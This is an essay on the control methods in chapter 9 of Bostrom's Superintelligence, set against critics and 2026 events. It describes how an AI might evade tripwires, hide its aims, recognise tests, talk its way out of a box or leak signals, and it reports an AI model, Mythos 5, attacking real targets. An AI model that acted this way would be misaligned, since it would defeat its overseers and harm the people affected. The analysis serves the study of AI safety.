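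### Why the first system has to be safe

Bostrom therefore concludes (p. 129) that a project must put its control method in place before the system becomes superintelligent, because it cannot add one after the system has gained a decisive strategic advantage. The method must also work in the first system to reach superintelligence. The project would be relying on it under conditions that no earlier trial could fully reproduce.

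The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, thinks that people can reasonably expect to meet this requirement. He distinguishes unsolved problems where everyone knows roughly where the solution will come from, such as building an electric car with a range of 600 kilometres in early 2016, from those that nobody has any idea how to solve, such as bringing back a live Tyrannosaurus. Agar puts the control problem in the first group because he expects progress in AI itself to provide the solution.

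His reason is that agency, the ability to form plans about the world and carry them out, will arrive gradually. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand, but it could not plan a trip there. The first machines that do act on their own will be clumsy. If one of them develops a harmful goal, people will notice its bungled attempts and correct it much as parents correct a child, except that they can rewrite its code directly. People will have many chances to do this, and the machines will keep one another in check as they improve. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who is similarly confident that engineers will simply change an AI whose decisions they regret.

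Agar also makes the fair point that Bostrom's thought experiments show people could do little about a superintelligence that had already formed the goal of wiping them out, but not that progress in AI is likely to produce one.

Bostrom had anticipated much of the argument from gradual progress. In chapter 8 he imagines decades in which crude AI systems cause accidents and smarter ones cause fewer, until everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer (pp. 117–118). That pattern holds until an AI is smart enough for a treacherous turn. Agar's method depends on people seeing the bad goal while the AI is still clumsy. It fails if the goal does no harm at that stage, or if the corrections teach the machine what people notice.

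The events of 2026 give some support to both of them. They fit Agar's pattern in that agency arrived step by step, a fairly clumsy agent misbehaved, people caught it, and its successors scored better. But the investigators could not tell whether the successors had better motives or were better at recognizing tests, and Agar's optimism depends on the answer.

Hanson challenges the requirement for a different reason: he doubts that there will be a decisive first system at all. In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a response to Bostrom's book, he accepts that machines will eventually outdo people at nearly every mental task. But he finds it implausible that a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources could go, within weeks or so, from a machine that a person with ordinary tools can beat to one that takes over the world. He argues that progress usually comes from many small innovations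 in many places, so no single project should get that far ahead. *Superintelligence 13* also reports his view that shared institutions would keep the peace in such a world. People trust their neighbours because they all live under the same institutions, whether or not they share the same values, and AIs could live under them too.

Bostrom's best reply is that the takeoff need not be so sudden. One lasting months, with a leader half a year ahead, could be enough, and a leading project can copy what others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. Institutions restrain neighbours because no neighbour can defeat all the others. They would restrain AIs only while power stayed divided and the AIs did not combine against people. But Hanson's objection considerably weakens the first-system requirement, because one failure might be survivable in a slow takeoff with many competing systems.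 The argument about testing would still hold, since an unsafe AI could pass its tests at any speed of progress.

Agar reads Bostrom as calling for a delay until somebody solves the control problem. Whether or not this is the right reading of the 2014 book, Bostrom does not take that position in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). There he considers only the interests of people now alive, who will die of ageing and disease if nothing changes, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On many of the assumptions he tries, even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting to avoid a long wait. The best plan is often to move quickly until the system is nearly ready, then pause briefly before full deployment to make it safer.

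The restriction to existing people matters a great deal here, because someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent has a much stronger reason to wait. The paper also does not drop the requirement that a control method be in place before a machine can dominate the world. It considers how much remaining risk is worth accepting, and places the most valuable period of safety work late, when researchers can study something close to the real system. How much they could learn in a short pause would depend on whether they had better evidence than the system's good behaviour.

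## The eight control methods and the turn to values

Since good behaviour in testing cannot show that a machine is safe, a project needs some other way to prevent harm. Bostrom discusses eight methods and divides them into two groups. Motivation selection shapes the machine's final goals, while capability control limits what the machine can achieve without changing those goals (pp. 129, 138).

Social integration is a borderline case between capability control and motivation selection. A machine living among other powerful agents might behave well because they would punish it for misbehaving. Bostrom counts this as capability control because, as he explains in note 9, the threat of punishment does not change what the machine ultimately wants. It only puts out of reach the outcomes in which the machine cheats and escapes the penalty, in the hope that cooperation is then its best remaining option.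 The philosopher John Danaher, in a summary of the chapter published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, still found the category confusing because incentives seem to overlap with motivation selection. They do overlap, since the most detailed incentive scheme in the chapter needs a specially chosen final goal.

The table follows the summary on p. 143, with the main weakness that emerges from the discussion of each method.

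| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability control** | | |
| Boxing | Confines the machine and restricts the information that leaves it | The machine may talk its way out, and a tighter box makes it less useful |
| Incentives | Makes cooperation pay, through society or through rewards from the project | Society cannot punish a machine with a decisive strategic advantage, and rewards work only if the machine trusts the project |
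| Stunting | Limits the machine's hardware, faculties or data | Too little leaves it dangerous, too much leaves it useless |
| Tripwires | Test the machine, perhaps secretly, and shut it down at signs of danger | A superintelligence may evade them, and an impatient project may ignore them |
| **Motivation selection** | | |
| Direct specification | Programmers write out the rules or values | Nobody can state them precisely enough |
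| Domesticity | Gives the machine modest goals with a narrow scope | "Small impact" is hard to define |
| Indirect normativity | Gives the machine a procedure for working out the right values | No specific weakness in chapter 9; fuller discussion in chapter 13 |
| Augmentation | Starts from a system with acceptable motives, such as a human brain, and makes it more intelligent | The motives may not survive, and a new seed AI has none to start from |

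The two classes also pose different engineering problems. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, approach the list as specialists in requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system has to do. They expect that engineers could use existing theory to treat capability control as a set of ordinary constraints. They think motivation selection is much harder, because that theory covers the goals of the people who want the system but not goals that the system itself holds and may change while it runs.

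### Boxes and stunted machines

Boxing suits machines of many designs, combines with most other methods, and is unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway (p. 130). But people may overlook a hole in the box. A computer with no robotic arms and no network connection might still send radio signals by moving electrons around its circuits in particular patterns. In 1975 Steven Dompier wrote a program that used this effect to play music from an Altair 8800 through a nearby transistor radio (note 4). A metal cage would block the signals, but people would have to foresee the need for one. Bostrom suggests that people who have been certain *N* times that a system was finally safe, and wrong each time, should not put the chance that it is safe above 1/(*N* + 1) the next time (note 5).

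The machine could also persuade its human gatekeepers to release it, as Yudkowsky's AI-box games suggested. Limiting it to yes-or-no answers would make persuasion harder. Complete isolation would prevent persuasion but make the machine useless, and even measuring its power consumption would let information out (p. 131).

Stunting involves a similar trade-off between safety and usefulness. A superintelligence given nothing but facts about peptide chemistry might still infer what instruments the chemists used, how advanced their science was, and something about the minds that designed the experiments (p. 136). Bostrom therefore advises against relying mainly on withholding data. He sees more use for slow hardware and missing faculties during development, when a project may want to hold a machine at an intermediate level and test it there.

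### The reward tokens, worked through

Society can supply incentives only where there is a balance of power, and even then the project may not get the outcome it hoped for. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips will use its share of the world's resources for paperclips. Bostrom compares this to a billionaire who endows a foundation and lets a random word generator choose its mission (p. 132).

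The project could instead reward the machine itself. It is hard to know what to offer a machine with unknown goals, so Bostrom suggests giving it a final goal that makes it easy to reward. For example, its only final goal might be that nobody ever presses a certain red button. The button need not do anything, and could even be a lump of Play-Doh, as long as the machine believes that cooperating makes the button less likely to be pressed.

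A refinement, which Bostrom credits to the researcher Carl Shulman (note 11), replaces the button with "cryptographic reward tokens" (p. 133). These are secret number sequences that serve as keys to ciphers in the machine's motivation system. The project generates them before it creates the machine, stores them where it can quickly destroy them, and hands them out steadily while the machine cooperates. The machine's goal is to have the tokens themselves, so it gains nothing by giving itself a false belief that it has them (note 13).

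The machine's utility, a number measuring how fully it has achieved its goal, has an upper limit. The first token provides 99% of the maximum, the next provides 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose the machine believes that cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next token, while defecting carries at least a 2% risk. Let 1 stand for all the utility it can still gain, and assume that losing a token ends the supply. Then:

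value of cooperating > 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801

value of defecting ≤ 0.98 × 1 = 0.98

The value of cooperating includes only the next token, while the value of defecting is based on a successful rebel getting everything it could want. Cooperating still has the higher value, but the guaranteed margin is only 0.0001.

Later tokens widen the margin. If each carries a 1% risk, the value *V* of cooperating satisfies *V* = 0.99(0.99 + 0.01*V*), so *V* is about 0.99 and the margin is about 0.01. That is roughly the difference between the two risks, so the scheme depends on how the machine estimates them. It also assumes that a lost token ends the supply, since a machine that could keep collecting tokens after a failed rebellion would have little to lose by trying.

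Bostrom points out that the machine may not trust people to deliver its reward tokens. Its operators might change their minds, raise the standard, fail to notice that it had done its part, or become unable to deliver. Suppose, for illustration, that it sees a 3% risk of losing each token even if it cooperates. Cooperating is then worth about 0.97, and a rebellion with a 98% chance of capturing the whole supply looks better.

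He also objects that the project must be able to tell whether the machine's work serves the project's interests, or it will reward the wrong things. Secrecy could fail too, because a superintelligence might recover the numbers from physical traces in the device that generated them, or break the ciphers with a new kind of computer (note 12).

The scheme also assumes that the project can give the machine exactly the final goal it intends. That may be easier when the goal involves strings of numbers rather than human happiness, but it is still motivation selection. The tokens could help a project that has partly solved that problem, but would do little otherwise.

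Bostrom adds another reason why a machine might cooperate, which he calls anthropic capture (Box 8, pp. 134–135). "Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about one's own situation as an observer. Suppose an AI thinks that it probably lives in a computer simulation. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it may still act as if its world were real, because it could make far more of them in a real world. But if it wants only forty-five virtual paperclips, it could get them all in a simulation, and if it also believes that the simulators reward cooperation, it may cooperate even when it could take over the world.

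Whether believing the world is simulated makes an AI more restrained depends on what it expects the simulators to reward. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real targets while describing them as simulated, so the belief can evidently accompany less restraint as well as more.

### Tripwires in practice

A tripwire can monitor a machine's behaviour, ability or internal processes (p. 137). One of Bostrom's behavioural tripwires is a fake internet port that shuts the machine down if it tries to connect. A project might also run frequent automatic tests of ability and pause if the machine improves unexpectedly fast. It might monitor internal processes for changes in how the machine represents its final goals, or for the first sign of a plan to deceive.

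Bostrom warns that a tripwire's value depends on how the project responds to it. If impatient managers restart the machine, or change it just enough to avoid triggering the tripwire next time, they have gained no safety (p. 138).

OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026, when it temporarily slowed the scaling of its models, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It cited an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach a critical level of hacking ability. The slowdown included a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new rule under which automatic monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes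 that the alarm is false, they must pause the run. This is a sensible answer to the problem of impatient managers, because it requires staff to pause when they are in doubt.

Bostrom also warns that some neural networks are too opaque for anyone to read the machine's thoughts, and suggests that this may be a reason to avoid them (p. 137). Developers built their leading systems from neural networks anyway. Many of these models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, which gives monitors something to read. But Fortune reports that research by Anthropic and others has found that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki said that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to conceal their motives.

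### Is containment easy, or impossible?

*Superintelligence 13* quotes a review of the book by the science writer Brian Clegg, who thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to simply pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. Clegg is right about a machine that runs in a known place and has already proved dangerous. OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a company can stop its own training runs.

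A machine that has given nobody a reason to stop it is harder to control. It might hide its aims until it has copied itself elsewhere or gained a decisive strategic advantage, and almost any final goal would give it a reason to prepare for an attempted shutdown. An off switch is useful while people can still notice the danger and act in time. Even then, it mostly delays the danger, because someone less careful may build an unrestrained machine, as *Superintelligence 13* observes.

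At the other extreme, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argue in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that the theory of computation rules out containment. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. They first suppose that a checking program could always tell whether a given program, with a given input, will harm people. For any computation, one can write a new program that runs it and, if it finishes, does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when the original computation finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given computation finishes. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so no such checker exists.

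This result is less damaging to containment than the paper's title implies. It rules out a checker that is right about every possible program, but a project only needs to be right about the one machine it builds. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligence would be too general for these techniques, because it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. That is a good reason to expect verification to be difficult, but it does not prove that every such machine is impossible to analyze.

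A checker could also block every program it cannot prove safe. This would stop some harmless programs, which is not allowed under the definition of containment, but worried developers might accept it. A physical box restricts a machine whether or not anyone can predict what it will do. The more serious threat to containment is still the practical one that a superintelligence might outwit its guards.

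### Giving the machine acceptable goals

Motivation selection would avoid the contest between the machine and its guards, since a machine with acceptable goals would not try to escape. The most obvious method is direct specification, and the standard example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), Danaher imagines a superintelligent robot that obeys this law by putting everyone into an artificial coma.

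A better definition of harm might prevent that outcome, but the programmers would also have to say how to weigh a small risk to many people against a large risk to a few, and whether animals count. Human laws are vague too, but judges and juries can usually set aside an absurd reading, and legislators can revise a law that works badly (pp. 139–140).

Giving the machine a value to maximize does not remove the problem. A machine whose goal is the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain might strip its digital minds of everything that its definition of pleasure treats as unnecessary. If that definition is slightly wrong, the machine could fill the universe with computations that feel nothing (p. 140).

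Domesticity gives the machine a more modest goal. A question-answering machine, for example, might aim to answer correctly while otherwise affecting the world as little as possible. The programmers would still have to define "as little as possible" so that the machine's measure of its impact matched theirs. Domesticity combines well with boxing, because the machine would ideally be unable to escape and unwilling to try. Bostrom nevertheless advises designing each safeguard as if it were the only one, since a leaky bucket inside another leaky bucket still lets water out (note 27).

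With indirect normativity, the programmers specify how to find the right values and leave much of the work to the machine. Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition is the main example. Augmentation avoids designing values from scratch, but whether a project can use it depends on the route to superintelligence. It might suit an enhanced human brain or a detailed computer copy of one, and if either came first, most other ways of selecting motives would not apply (pp. 142–143).

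Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could understand what people meant without caring about it (p. 121), so its understanding alone would not make all this effort unnecessary. Mythos 5 illustrates the distinction, since it continued an attack that it could usually recognize as out of bounds.

The reply leaves room for a better version of the objection. Bostrom mostly imagines programmers who write a goal in code, where a word like "happiness" has no meaning until they define it mathematically (p. 186). Today's developers train neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing, and the networks learn from it to use such words competently. They can then describe the character they want in ordinary language and train the networks towards it.

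Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, is an example. It explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. Anthropic's reason is that its models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

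In Bostrom's terms, this is a mixture of methods. The firm rules are a form of direct specification, although people wrote them in English rather than code. The priority on oversight resembles motivational scaffolding, an idea from chapter 12 in which an AI starts with temporary goals that include letting its programmers replace them (p. 191). Scaffolding is meant to work while the AI is clever enough to represent human values but not yet powerful enough to resist correction. Current models seem to be in roughly that position.

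Training therefore makes it easier to express a goal but harder to know which goal the machine has. A programmer can inspect a goal written in code, but a developer who trains a model on a constitution cannot simply inspect the model to see whether it has adopted the constitution's values or only learned to behave consistently with them in the situations that came up in training.

### The handover to the later chapters

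Bostrom ends chapter 9 by advising against ranking the methods and choosing the best one (p. 144). A weak method may be worth using if it combines well with others, and a strong one may be a bad choice if it rules out other safeguards. The possible combinations depend on the kind of machine, so he compares four kinds in chapter 10.

An oracle answers questions. A project can box it, give it domestic goals, and check its answers by putting the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. If they agree, the answer is more likely to be true, because there are many ways to mislead people and deceptive oracles would have to choose the same one (p. 147). But an oracle could give its operator enormous power, which brings back the first principal–agent problem.

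A genie carries out a command and waits for the next. It is harder to box, and an order to stop would not help if completing the previous command had become its final goal (p. 149). A genie could show people a preview of the results before acting. *Superintelligence 15*, a post for the same online reading group, points out, however, that an AI that misunderstands people's values may not know which details would alarm them.

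A sovereign pursues broad goals without waiting for orders. Boxing and domesticity are of little use here, so safety depends almost entirely on its motives. But its makers could design it to give no person or group special influence. The fourth kind, a tool, is supposed to have no goals of its own. Bostrom doubts this would hold for a very powerful tool, because its search for solutions might produce a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it (p. 153). He does not say which of the four is safest.

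In chapter 11, Bostrom considers a world with many superintelligent agents, where social integration might work. He concludes that even a stable balance of power would leave the original agency problem unsolved and add the problem of getting the agents to coordinate (p. 184).

Bostrom opens chapter 12 by arguing that capability control is only a stopgap, so motivation selection will be needed unless superintelligence is to be confined forever (p. 185). The rest of the chapter is about the value-loading problem. Bostrom finds reinforcement learning unpromising because a sufficiently intelligent machine would tend to seize control of its reward signal. He is more hopeful about having the machine learn human values from evidence, though he says this needs more research (pp. 207–208). In chapter 13 he supposes that developers can load any value they like, and asks which one they should choose.
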